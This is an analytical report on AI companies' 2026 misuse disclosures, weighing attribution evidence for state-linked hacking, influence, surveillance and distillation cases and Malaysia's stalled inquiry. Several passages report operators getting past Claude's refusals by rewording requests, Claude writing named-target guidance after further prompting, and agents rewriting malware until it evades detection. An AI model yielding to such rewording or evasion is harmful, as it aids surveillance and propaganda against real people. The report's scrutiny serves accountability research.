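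The advisory would be strong corroboration if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each traced requests to Alibaba separately and the agencies had compared their records, because three competitors would all have had to make the same mistake for the finding to be wrong. If the agencies mostly repeated what each company told them about its own model, the advisory adds official endorsement to claims that each still rest on one company's records. It is not clear which happened.

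The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Its account of Moonshot mentioned Claude Opus, an older line of models. This suggests that the agencies had another source or were less careful than they should have been. Moonshot might have reached Fable through another provider or bought transcripts from a reseller, in which case the agencies may have known something that Anthropic had not published. Otherwise, the most prominent accusation of the summer lacks support from Anthropic.

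A little evidence does not depend on American companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examined Chinese research papers and found one, from the University of Science and Technology of China, on avoiding detection during distillation. That paper supports the general claim that Chinese researchers want to conceal distillation, but it does not show that Alibaba or Moonshot did so.

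The most important part of the advisory may be the agencies' recommendation that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This would spoil the data that distillers collect and make it harder for them to know when to switch accounts. But The Next Web pointed out that customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers. A customer whose account is closed can at least complain, but a programmer who gets slightly faulty code from Claude would probably assume the model had made a mistake.

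## September 2026: reports that name officials, contractors and friendly governments

Distillation was one of seven subjects in the review Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The others were hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology and conventional weapons, in cases the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the victims were outside Anthropic, so the company had less to gain from these accusations than from accusing Alibaba. Some of the accused were also unusual, including officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States, as well as a French advertising agency and an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor.

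### Russian espionage against Ukraine

The most extensive hacking case involved GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, European defence and diplomatic bodies, military drone makers, and people involved in American foreign policy.

Spies normally have to build a new tool once security firms learn to recognise the old one. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 automated this work with AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until nothing detected it, then moved it to disposable servers ready for use. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions behind this process. If it works as well as Anthropic describes, creating a new detection takes defenders more work than evading it takes the group.

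The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, and used stolen guest information to identify people connected with Ukraine.

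Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, including those that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit" more than 20. Some accounts of GTG-1002 had likewise described targets as victims.

Anthropic gave no level of confidence for the attribution. One operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz", and the group's methods and targets were "consistent with" Russian state espionage. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) sensibly called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked". Still, the targets are much better evidence here than they were for GTG-1002, because few countries besides Russia would spy on Ukrainian military targets, drone suppliers and the WhatsApp messages of former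 Ukrainian officials in one campaign. Outsiders can also check more of the evidence, because Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July and Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which it had withheld from the public for GTG-1002.

### An influence operation for Emirati officials

Anthropic removed an account whose user ran an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, the user repeated a file of instructions that set out a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

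The user wrote testimony for two named people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council and used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. The purpose was to make material that served one party to the Sudan conflict sound like evidence from independent witnesses.

Anthropic contradicted itself about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, it says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The Council broadcasts its sessions, so Anthropic could have compared the drafts with the recordings.

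Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials, whom it did not name. It disclosed that the instructions listed senior officials as the intended recipients, and that the user paid for the network of fake accounts. From this, readers can tell who was supposed to receive the work but not who ordered it, because a consultant hoping for a government contract might address unsolicited work to the same officials. Anthropic nevertheless called the operation "UAE-directed", and may have had unpublished evidence that officials ordered it.

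Anthropic put the operation in Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it ran on several social media platforms. Anthropic could not confirm wide public attention or any effect on policy, so it did not rate the operation higher.

### Iranian propaganda institutions

The users of three Iranian accounts told Claude where they worked, so Anthropic needed fewer inferences to identify them. They belonged to, or worked for, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of a government ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Official footers on their documents and public information about the people involved supported this. Anthropic gave no level of confidence, but this is probably the best-supported attribution to a state body in its review, because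 an impostor would have had to forge a lot of paperwork.

Some of the work was ordinary government business, such as organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. But the users also hid the state's role in its messages by having Claude write posts that seemed to come from foreign writers, independent news sources or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND.

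The Mashhad command room also ran a "content factory" named Catapult, which used dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reports. Catapult paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The users worked in six languages and planned to work in 20. Anthropic found some of the content on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards and rated the activity Category Three.

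Iran's intelligence rivals would have wanted much of this material. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the users got around the block with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They then gave the American company a ministry's nine-part plan for influence abroad.

### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic used Claude to look for informants in Syria. The user wanted people with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, which the Chinese government regards as terrorist. Anthropic described the method in enough detail to reconstruct the main steps:

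1. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with other software.
2. Claude turned them into Chinese-language profiles that noted money troubles, separation from family or disillusionment, and scored how approachable each person was.
3. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing.
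4. Claude formatted the results, probably for a case officer.

The user offered payment for reports on the units. Anthropic did not report that anyone accepted. Claude refused to help with some tasks, including covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale.

Anthropic judged "with low confidence" that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. It gave no separate confidence level for the more important claim that the work was for the Chinese state at all. The best evidence for that claim is that the user looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Pressuring those relatives would require help from the Chinese security services. The user had also drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government offices, which suggests a contractor. A freelancer who hoped to sell information to the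 state might have done the same things.

Many intelligence services recruit informants in armed groups, so this part of the operation resembles conventional espionage. But the user also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned campaigns to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic's rules forbid surveillance and profiling without consent, and as written they apply to any government.

### A surveillance vendor with unnamed customers

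In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each answer. The system produced formal Arabic briefings styled like government reports. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake personas, some for and some against the Iranian government.

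Anthropic attributed the work to the Israeli-Singaporean company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or someone acting for it. It wrote that its findings "independently corroborate" a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists that had found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The capabilities in the brochure closely matched what Anthropic saw, but Anthropic disclosed no other evidence that the account belonged to S2T. If it identified the company partly from the brochure, the match cannot also confirm the brochure independently. A registration record or an employee's name would link the account to S2T without relying on the brochure.

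Anthropic found no sign that S2T had used the later stages of its system against real people before the ban. It thought the customers were probably in the Gulf but did not say which governments, if any, they served.

### The other cases

The next table covers Anthropic's other cases with a possible state or political purpose, except distillation and a Turkish company's election-manipulation platform in Malaysia.

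| Who, according to Anthropic | What they did | Tie to a state | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Produced pro-Russian radio content and forged government documents | Russian state-directed | Category Four |
| Four users working with Russian state media | Wrote articles and broadcast scripts | High confidence that the work reached state media | At least one script aired |
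| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites | None found | At least 8,913 articles; Category Two |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live chats with his contacts | None; they opposed the government | Category Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news for rural viewers | None found | At least 300 false stories; Category Three |
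| One person in Kenya | Wrote fake grassroots posts praising a minister | None found | Category One |
| Chinese religious affairs desk | Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Government-aligned | Replaced teams of analysts |
| Chinese municipal police and security users | Monitored dissidents at home and abroad | Linked to local state organs | Named ten citizens for "control" |
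| Chinese contractor | Wrote briefings on dissidents and foreign news | Medium confidence that clients were in government | 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| Two Iranian units | Built tools to identify and profile Iranians | High confidence in a tie to paramilitary security bodies | One unit claimed 6,388 profiles in a year |
| Three other Iranian actors | Profiled Israelis, tracked US warships, built spyware | "Iran-nexus" in two cases | Varied |
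| Consultant in Mali | Built a phone interception system | Probably worked for state intelligence | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Operators in Changsha, China, two of them students | Looked for software flaws and broke into companies | No government body named | About 50 targets |
| Six weapons projects in China, Russia and Yemen | Worked on rockets, drones, jamming and procurement | Varied | One rocket test, apparently a failure |

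The company also described four hacking cases involving criminals or activists, a network of fake dating apps, and five biology cases.

The review has 32 numbered cases outside distillation and biology, and Anthropic gave an explicit level of confidence in only five. In those five, it usually attached the level to a particular claim, such as whether a user was a contractor, which is more informative than a single "high confidence" for everything, as in the GTG-1002 case.

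Anthropic also admitted several failures. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for the Chinese police users, but when prompted further, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but wrote much of the software they used for surveillance. An advertisement would have left out these details, as well as the invented passwords in the GTG-1002 case.

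### Skill no longer points to a state

In November 2025, Anthropic called GTG-1002's operation "highly sophisticated". Investigators have long treated skill as a clue to state backing, because governments can pay for teams of specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was responsible.

Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website program. They then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with older leaks, so anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

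AI makes an attacker's skill much weaker evidence of state backing. Suppose that 60% of state-backed groups but only 3% of other attackers could once break into a dozen organisations in a month. Seeing such a campaign would have multiplied the odds of state backing by 20, the ratio of the two figures. If AI raises those figures to 90% and 45%, the same campaign only doubles the odds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an investigator who still treats skill as strong evidence of state backing will blame governments too often.

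The Changsha case shows how hard it has become to tell state-backed hacking from other hacking. The operators ran groups of AI agents in parallel and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic called this a "sustained espionage operation", and some of the material they collected suited the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic also wrote that the operators focused their hands-on intrusions "exclusively" on victims in China, although it reported elsewhere that they took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Much of this could be the work of ambitious students building a portfolio as easily as the work of hackers employed by a state.

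Attackers can also make an innocent customer look guilty. The French-speaking activist worked for a month through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the customer's account. Requests made with stolen keys appear among the customer's own, so an investigator who doesn't notice the theft could ban the customer whose keys were stolen.

### Early detection and its limits

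Anthropic stopped some operations while their users were still building them. It disrupted the French agency's sites before they had a real audience, and banned the S2T account during a pilot. An early ban does more for the people such a system would have tracked than a careful report afterwards.

But early action makes the accusation harder to check, because there may be no public posts or victims to compare with the company's account. It also depends more on what users say they intend, and some projects would never have worked. Anthropic did not estimate how many of the unfinished operations would have succeeded if it had not intervened.

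A ban may also come too late to stop a finished product. In Mali, the consultant used Claude to design a system that could produce a dossier on any phone number and, at the consultant's request, skipped the check for a legal warrant. The system ran on local models, so closing the Claude account stopped the engineering help but not the surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reported that the government deployed the system anyway. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that the company had seen others move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

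Banned users can regain access to Claude. In one biology case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models, but the operator returned within days.

### Tips between companies and civil society

In one of two cases that began with outside information, OpenAI told Anthropic about a user in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 posts, some praising the energy minister and others attacking the opposition. The same person used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no government involvement.

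Such tips make it harder for a banned user to move to another company's model, but they can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI had misjudged the Kenyan user, its tip could have led a second company to start with the same suspicion. Anthropic wrote that it did its own investigation. That is the right safeguard, as long as the second company is willing to conclude that the first was wrong.

The Central African case began when All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, reported that Wagner had created and funded a radio station in Bangui, the capital. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user there who wrote the station's daily content, drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and scored employees on their articles. Anthropic linked the user to a Wagner influence branch that had reportedly come under Russia's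 foreign intelligence service. The user also wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, but Claude refused.

All Eyes on Wagner also confirmed the identities of people in the network. Its investigators used different evidence from Anthropic's, so their agreement is stronger confirmation than if both organisations had read the same prompts. The case had the widest reach of the influence operations in Anthropic's review because it involved a radio station that already had listeners.

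### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI's February 2026 report had already described a Chinese programme much larger than anything in Anthropic's review. Its evidence came largely from one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Those status reports described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics they described included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten critics.

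Officials have good reason to exaggerate in status reports, so the figures may be inflated. OpenAI searched online for matching activity and found some consistent with the tactics described. This is better evidence of the programme's existence than of its size. In the same publication, OpenAI linked a group of accounts to Rybar, a Russian network that posts under its own name. The accounts were also used to write material for social media profiles with no visible connection to Rybar.

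In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community in Israel. Users who prompted in Russian had asked ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and to remove any signs that the writers were Russian. The institute's website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany. That would be an odd mistake for a German or English speaker. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked by the site's supposed experts came from elsewhere on the internet.

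Readers could check much of this themselves. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

OpenAI's statement that the institute's index of national sovereignty cast Russia in a favourable light is less convincing. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) listed the United States first with 650.9, followed by China with 649.1. Russia scored 601.4, less than Switzerland. The accompanying text did praise Russia, though, and a believable index may have served the operators better than one with Russia at the top.

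OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It did not name a Russian government body and said it could not determine how the operators were connected to some real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. Fortune (2026) found the institute's website still online after the bans.

Google published four reports in 2026, and the February one named hacking groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reported that a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to profile targets, and that the Chinese group APT31 used it to plan tests of American organisations' weaknesses. Another Chinese group researched people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. Google did not claim that the research had led directly to the attacks.

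By November, Google's most important case had no named culprit. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described a system that compares widely used software before and after a security update. It works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it against others without waiting for a person. The code contained comments in Russian, and data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google was right not to name a group or a state, because criminals in several countries write in Russian and the targets did not suggest a government's interests.

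Google also had evidence beyond the prompts. Its May report had drawn on Gemini, Google's own research and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, now part of Google. In November it could therefore describe attackers who may never have used its model. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting such systems, which is further reason not to infer a state from the method.

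### Which countries the companies name

Counting the countries named in the reports is a rough test of even-handedness. The countries for Google's May report come from Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, and those for its September report come from Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*.

| Report | Countries tied to state-backed or state-linked activity | Private operators elsewhere |
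|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Russia, China, Iran | Israel |
| Google, January 2025 (detailed chapters) | Iran, China, North Korea, Russia | None |
| Google, February 2026 | Iran, China, North Korea, Russia | Not counted |
| OpenAI, February 2026 (main findings) | China, Russia | Cambodia |
| Google, May 2026 | China, North Korea, Russia | Not counted |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Russia | People in Israel, role unclear |
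| Google, September 2026 | China, Iran, Russia | Not counted |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | China, Russia, Iran, UAE, Mali | France, Turkey, Israel and Singapore, Bangladesh, Kenya |
| Google, November 2026 | China | Russian speakers, location unknown |

The same four adversaries of the United States dominate the middle column, and only Anthropic added other governments. Even in Anthropic's review, China, Russia and Iran account for 15 of the 17 cases with some tie to a state, or 88%, on a generous count that includes defence suppliers. Seven of the cases involve China, four Russia, four Iran, one the UAE and one Mali.

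None of these reports names an operation by the United States or by Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, its closest intelligence partners. The nearest cases involve the Emirati officials, the French agency and the Israeli companies. Anthropic did not find that a government directed the French agency. Meta, by contrast, exposed fake accounts in 2022 that were linked to people associated with the US military.

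AI companies might have a reason to protect countries whose funds invest in them. MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate of Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. The same year, a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These purchases don't show how much Abu Dhabi owns today or whether it has any influence. But Anthropic accused Emirati officials two years after the sale, which is some evidence that the investment did not keep it from speaking publicly.

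### Innocent explanations and bias

Regional blocks probably explain part of the pattern. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there break its rules just by connecting, and the tools for hiding a location can attract attention. Suppose blocked countries run 40 operations in total and friendly countries run another 40, and Anthropic finds half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. It would find 20 and four, so 83% of its cases would come from blocked countries even though both groups misused the model equally.

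The companies also choose where to look. For its biology research, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not mention a similar search for institutions in friendly countries. A company has sensible reasons to start with adversaries, including the greater danger they pose to its own country. But if it searches mainly for adversaries, most of what it finds will involve them, even if every investigator is fair.

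Secrecy about the biology cases is a weaker sign of favouritism. Anthropic withheld the scientists' countries and institutions because it did not claim that they meant harm, and identifying them could put them in danger. Most of the cases involved users who had evaded its regional blocks, so it was probably not protecting American allies. It was less cautious with the Changsha students, publishing their city, their type of department and one student's former employer, which might be enough for a classmate to identify them.

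Government contracts may explain why American agencies do not appear in these reports. An agency that wants to analyse intelligence with a model can buy access and negotiate the terms, so the company has no misuse to report. Some customers also have agreements that the company will keep no record of their requests, which would make abuse harder to find. Contracts explain the absence of covert propaganda less well, because a contractor could use an ordinary chatbot subscription today, just as the operators of the network that Meta exposed used ordinary social media accounts.

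Anthropic's selection of cases is the least persuasive explanation. The company said that it had chosen the "most notable and novel" activity and that the cases were not typical. That could explain the absence of routine abuse by a friendly country's police, but hardly that of a covert American operation, which would have been more newsworthy than the fake grassroots posts about Kenyan electricity prices it included.

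Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic found no such operation or found one and decided not to publish it. The companies have named an Emirati operation and Israeli firms, which is evidence that they don't expose only America's enemies. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat the US government, which can regulate them, buy from them and compel them to hand over records. They could reduce the doubt by saying whether they have ever closed an account for covert work on behalf of the United States or one of its closest allies.

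## September to November 2026: how the accused and their governments answered

Malaysia's response to Anthropic's September review is unusually well documented because members of its parliament kept asking about it. On the published evidence, the operation there was commercial rather than state-backed, since Anthropic named a company that sold the service but no customer. It was still awkward for the government because some of the work favoured the prime minister.

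### What Anthropic alleged

Anthropic calls the operation GTG-84005. It banned a Claude account whose user had built a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The platform's makers presented it as a defence against disinformation, but in their own documents they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic reported "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and wrote that BBS sold access to the platform. It did not describe the links or say how confident it was in them.

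The platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data, election data and millions of voter records, and looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty. It controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before being put to use. It also supplied a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote real Malaysian journalism under invented bylines and republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source. The operators wrote dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of this work, but the operators reworded their requests and carried on.

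Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. It also found that the operators had pursued a contract with the national communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), but found no evidence that they had succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) reported that they had pursued it "unsuccessfully". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, because a contract that the operators never mentioned to Claude might have left no trace in Anthropic's records.

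A thousand accounts could plausibly supply a million views if each viewed Anwar's posts 1,000 times, or about 33 times a day for a month, assuming X counted repeat views. Anthropic did not report whether the platform delivered those views. The operators' own dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior government official, whom Anthropic did not name. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and anyone who sells fake popularity has a reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic saw no sign that the campaign had reached real communities and placed it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. The Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet pointed out in *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) that Anthropic had not said when the operation began or how long it lasted.

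Anthropic was also inconsistent about the dossiers. It wrote that the operators had made up the allegations entirely, but in its list of findings it claimed only that Claude had looked for corroboration and found none, which does not prove the allegations false.

None of this shows who wanted the views. Someone in the government may have ordered them, or a supporter may have paid for them without telling anyone in office. The operators may also have boosted a famous account to show the regulator, or another possible customer, what their platform could do. That would fit well with their pursuit of a contract, but only a payment record or a named customer would settle the question.

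### The denials

MCMC answered the day after Anthropic published. *Laporan Anthropic* (Haizan, 2026) quoted the regulator's statement at length. MCMC said the matters Anthropic described were not part of its functions or mandate, and that it had taken no part in any such activities or dealings. It said it would seek explanations from the parties concerned and then decide what to do.

Anthropic had reported only that the operators wanted MCMC's business, and had not accused the regulator of taking part. The word "dealings" may cover sales talks, but MCMC did not say whether BBS or anyone else had ever offered it the platform.

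BBS posted its own denial on LinkedIn the same day, in Turkish. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reported on 15 September that the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". BBS said it was investigating whether someone, possibly a person formerly associated with the company, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It promised to file a criminal complaint with Turkish prosecutors once it had its first concrete findings.

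The denial is about as weak as evidence as China's was in 2025, but the explanation is more useful because it is specific. A former employee could have kept access to the company's email, code or servers, and in Anthropic's records that person's work might look like the company's. Nothing Anthropic published rules this out, but BBS published no evidence for it, and a company that had done what Anthropic alleged would have reason to give the same explanation. A criminal complaint would be better evidence than a LinkedIn post, because a prosecutor could then demand records from BBS.

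Malaysian politicians were more interested in who had commissioned the operation. On 12 September, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the youth wing of the MCA party and the Barisan Nasional coalition wanted a joint investigation and stronger laws before the next general election. Four days later, *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported a call for the government to find out who had financed and directed the operation. *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (Sheik Mazrul, 2026) reported that when someone in parliament wanted Anwar to address the allegations of fake support, a vice-president of Anwar's party sidestepped the request and called for guidelines instead.

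### The stalled inquiry

It is unclear when the regulator, MCMC, first asked Anthropic for information. The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026) reported on 4 November that it was already asking. The communications ministry confirmed this on 17 November in a written reply to Ronald Kiandee, an opposition MP. *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026) reported that the regulator wanted to establish who was behind the operation. It would decide whether to take legal action after reviewing Anthropic's information, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026). The government was also drafting a law on AI.

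On 23 November, 74 days after Anthropic's report, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the inquiry had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied. Wan Saiful Wan Jan, another member, complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November. Teo responded that a new answer would require new developments (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). This appears to be the latest public news of the inquiry.

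Teo also told members with evidence of AI manipulation involving Anwar's accounts to give it to parliament or the regulator, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026). Members who knew of the allegation only from Anthropic's report would have had no further evidence to give.

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the request, so the only description of the delay comes from a government with an interest in blaming somebody else. Anthropic may have ignored the regulator, been taking legal advice, or told the regulator to go through the American authorities. Without the text of the request, outsiders also cannot tell whether MCMC asked for a short explanation or for everything in the account.

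The regulator did not have to wait, however, because Anthropic had published domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts that it could investigate. MCMC could ask X about the fake accounts, and ask the election authorities how a foreign company might have obtained millions of voter records. It could also search its own files for offers from BBS without anyone's cooperation. It may have done some of this without announcing it, but nothing in Teo's answer indicated that it had.

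### Reasons to withhold the evidence

An AI company has serious reasons not to hand an account's contents to any government that asks, starting with the privacy of people who never used the account. The Malaysian operators worked with millions of voter records, so their files may contain personal details of people who know nothing about the case.

The files could also help a government find or discredit its critics. In Malaysia they would include the dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The operation had favoured the prime minister, and its operators had wanted business from MCMC, the regulator that was asking for information. If Anthropic gave MCMC everything, it might deliver the smears to the officials best placed to use them. Even if the regulator meant no harm, one employee could leak them.

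The consequences could be much worse in the operation where users impersonated an activist in chats with his contacts in Iran. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The users had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. They analysed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sorted people there by city, age, political views and arrest history.

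Iran's government could make the same argument as Malaysia's, that a foreign group had targeted its citizens and that it needed the records to investigate. It could then use those records to imprison people. A rule entitling every targeted government to the evidence would therefore protect voters in some countries and endanger dissidents in others.

As in the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic also has to keep future operators from learning its methods. This is a strong reason to keep detection signals secret but a weaker reason to withhold an ordinary registration record, because most people who run fake accounts already know that companies check email addresses and payment cards.

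These reasons do not cover everything MCMC might want to know. Anthropic could say when the account was active and whether it had seen a customer's name without exposing any voter or critic. It could also say whether the evidence linking the account to BBS involved identified employees or only servers and domains, which would help to test BBS's story about a former associate.

A request from BBS itself would raise a different problem. If BBS ran the account, it would learn little from the registration details. If someone else ran it, the details would belong to that person, whose privacy Anthropic also has to consider and who might be the person BBS wants to prosecute. By late 2026 people were proposing outside reviewers, who could compare both companies' records without giving either company the other's.

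### What an accused party can do

Whether people can get redress depends on who they are, because those with the most reason to see the evidence often have little power to obtain it.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account appeal | The banned user | Nothing; the company may agree to look again | The company judges its own decision |
| Public denial | Anyone | Nothing | Innocent and guilty parties both deny |
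| Defamation suit | A person or company that the accuser has identified | Documents and testimony, if the case gets that far, and damages | Cost, and strong American protection for speech |
| American court order for evidence | Someone with a foreign case under way or in prospect | Records and testimony from a company in the United States | The judge can refuse, and privacy law may protect conversations |
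| Treaty request | A government with a criminal case | Records, by way of an American court | Slow, and closed to private parties |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Legislators | Mainly answers from their own ministers and testimony from people within reach | Little power over a company abroad |

An appeal suits someone like the wrongly flagged penetration tester, who wants an account back, but it is useless to BBS, which says the account's activities were not its own. Asking Anthropic to restore the account would weaken that claim. Even a successful appeal would not oblige Anthropic to correct its published report.

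A defamation suit could in principle force a correction. BBS could sue in Turkey, but the SPEECH Act, a 2010 American law, generally stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, BBS would probably have to prove that the accusation was false and that Anthropic was at least careless. If the court treated BBS as a public figure, BBS would have to show that Anthropic knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

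California also lets defendants ask a judge for early dismissal of weak claims about public issues, and in state court this request normally halts the plaintiff's demands for documents. The rule protects journalists and researchers from companies that sue to silence them. But it could also defeat an innocent company's claim, because Anthropic holds the documents the company would need to show that the claim is strong.

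The other parties in the September review would face different obstacles:

- **The UAE.** American law does not let a government sue for defamation of itself. The officials whom Anthropic left unnamed would first have to show that the accusation was about them, which few would want to do.
- **S2T.** The company would have to show that neither it nor anyone acting for it built the surveillance platform.
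- **The NCRI.** Anthropic claimed that at least four of the people running the campaign worked for official NCRI media outlets, but could not verify how far the organisation controlled it. The NCRI can question its own staff, so it is in a good position to answer in detail.
- **LKM Company.** French law generally allows only three months to sue for defamation after publication. The French agency's time would run out around 10 December 2026.

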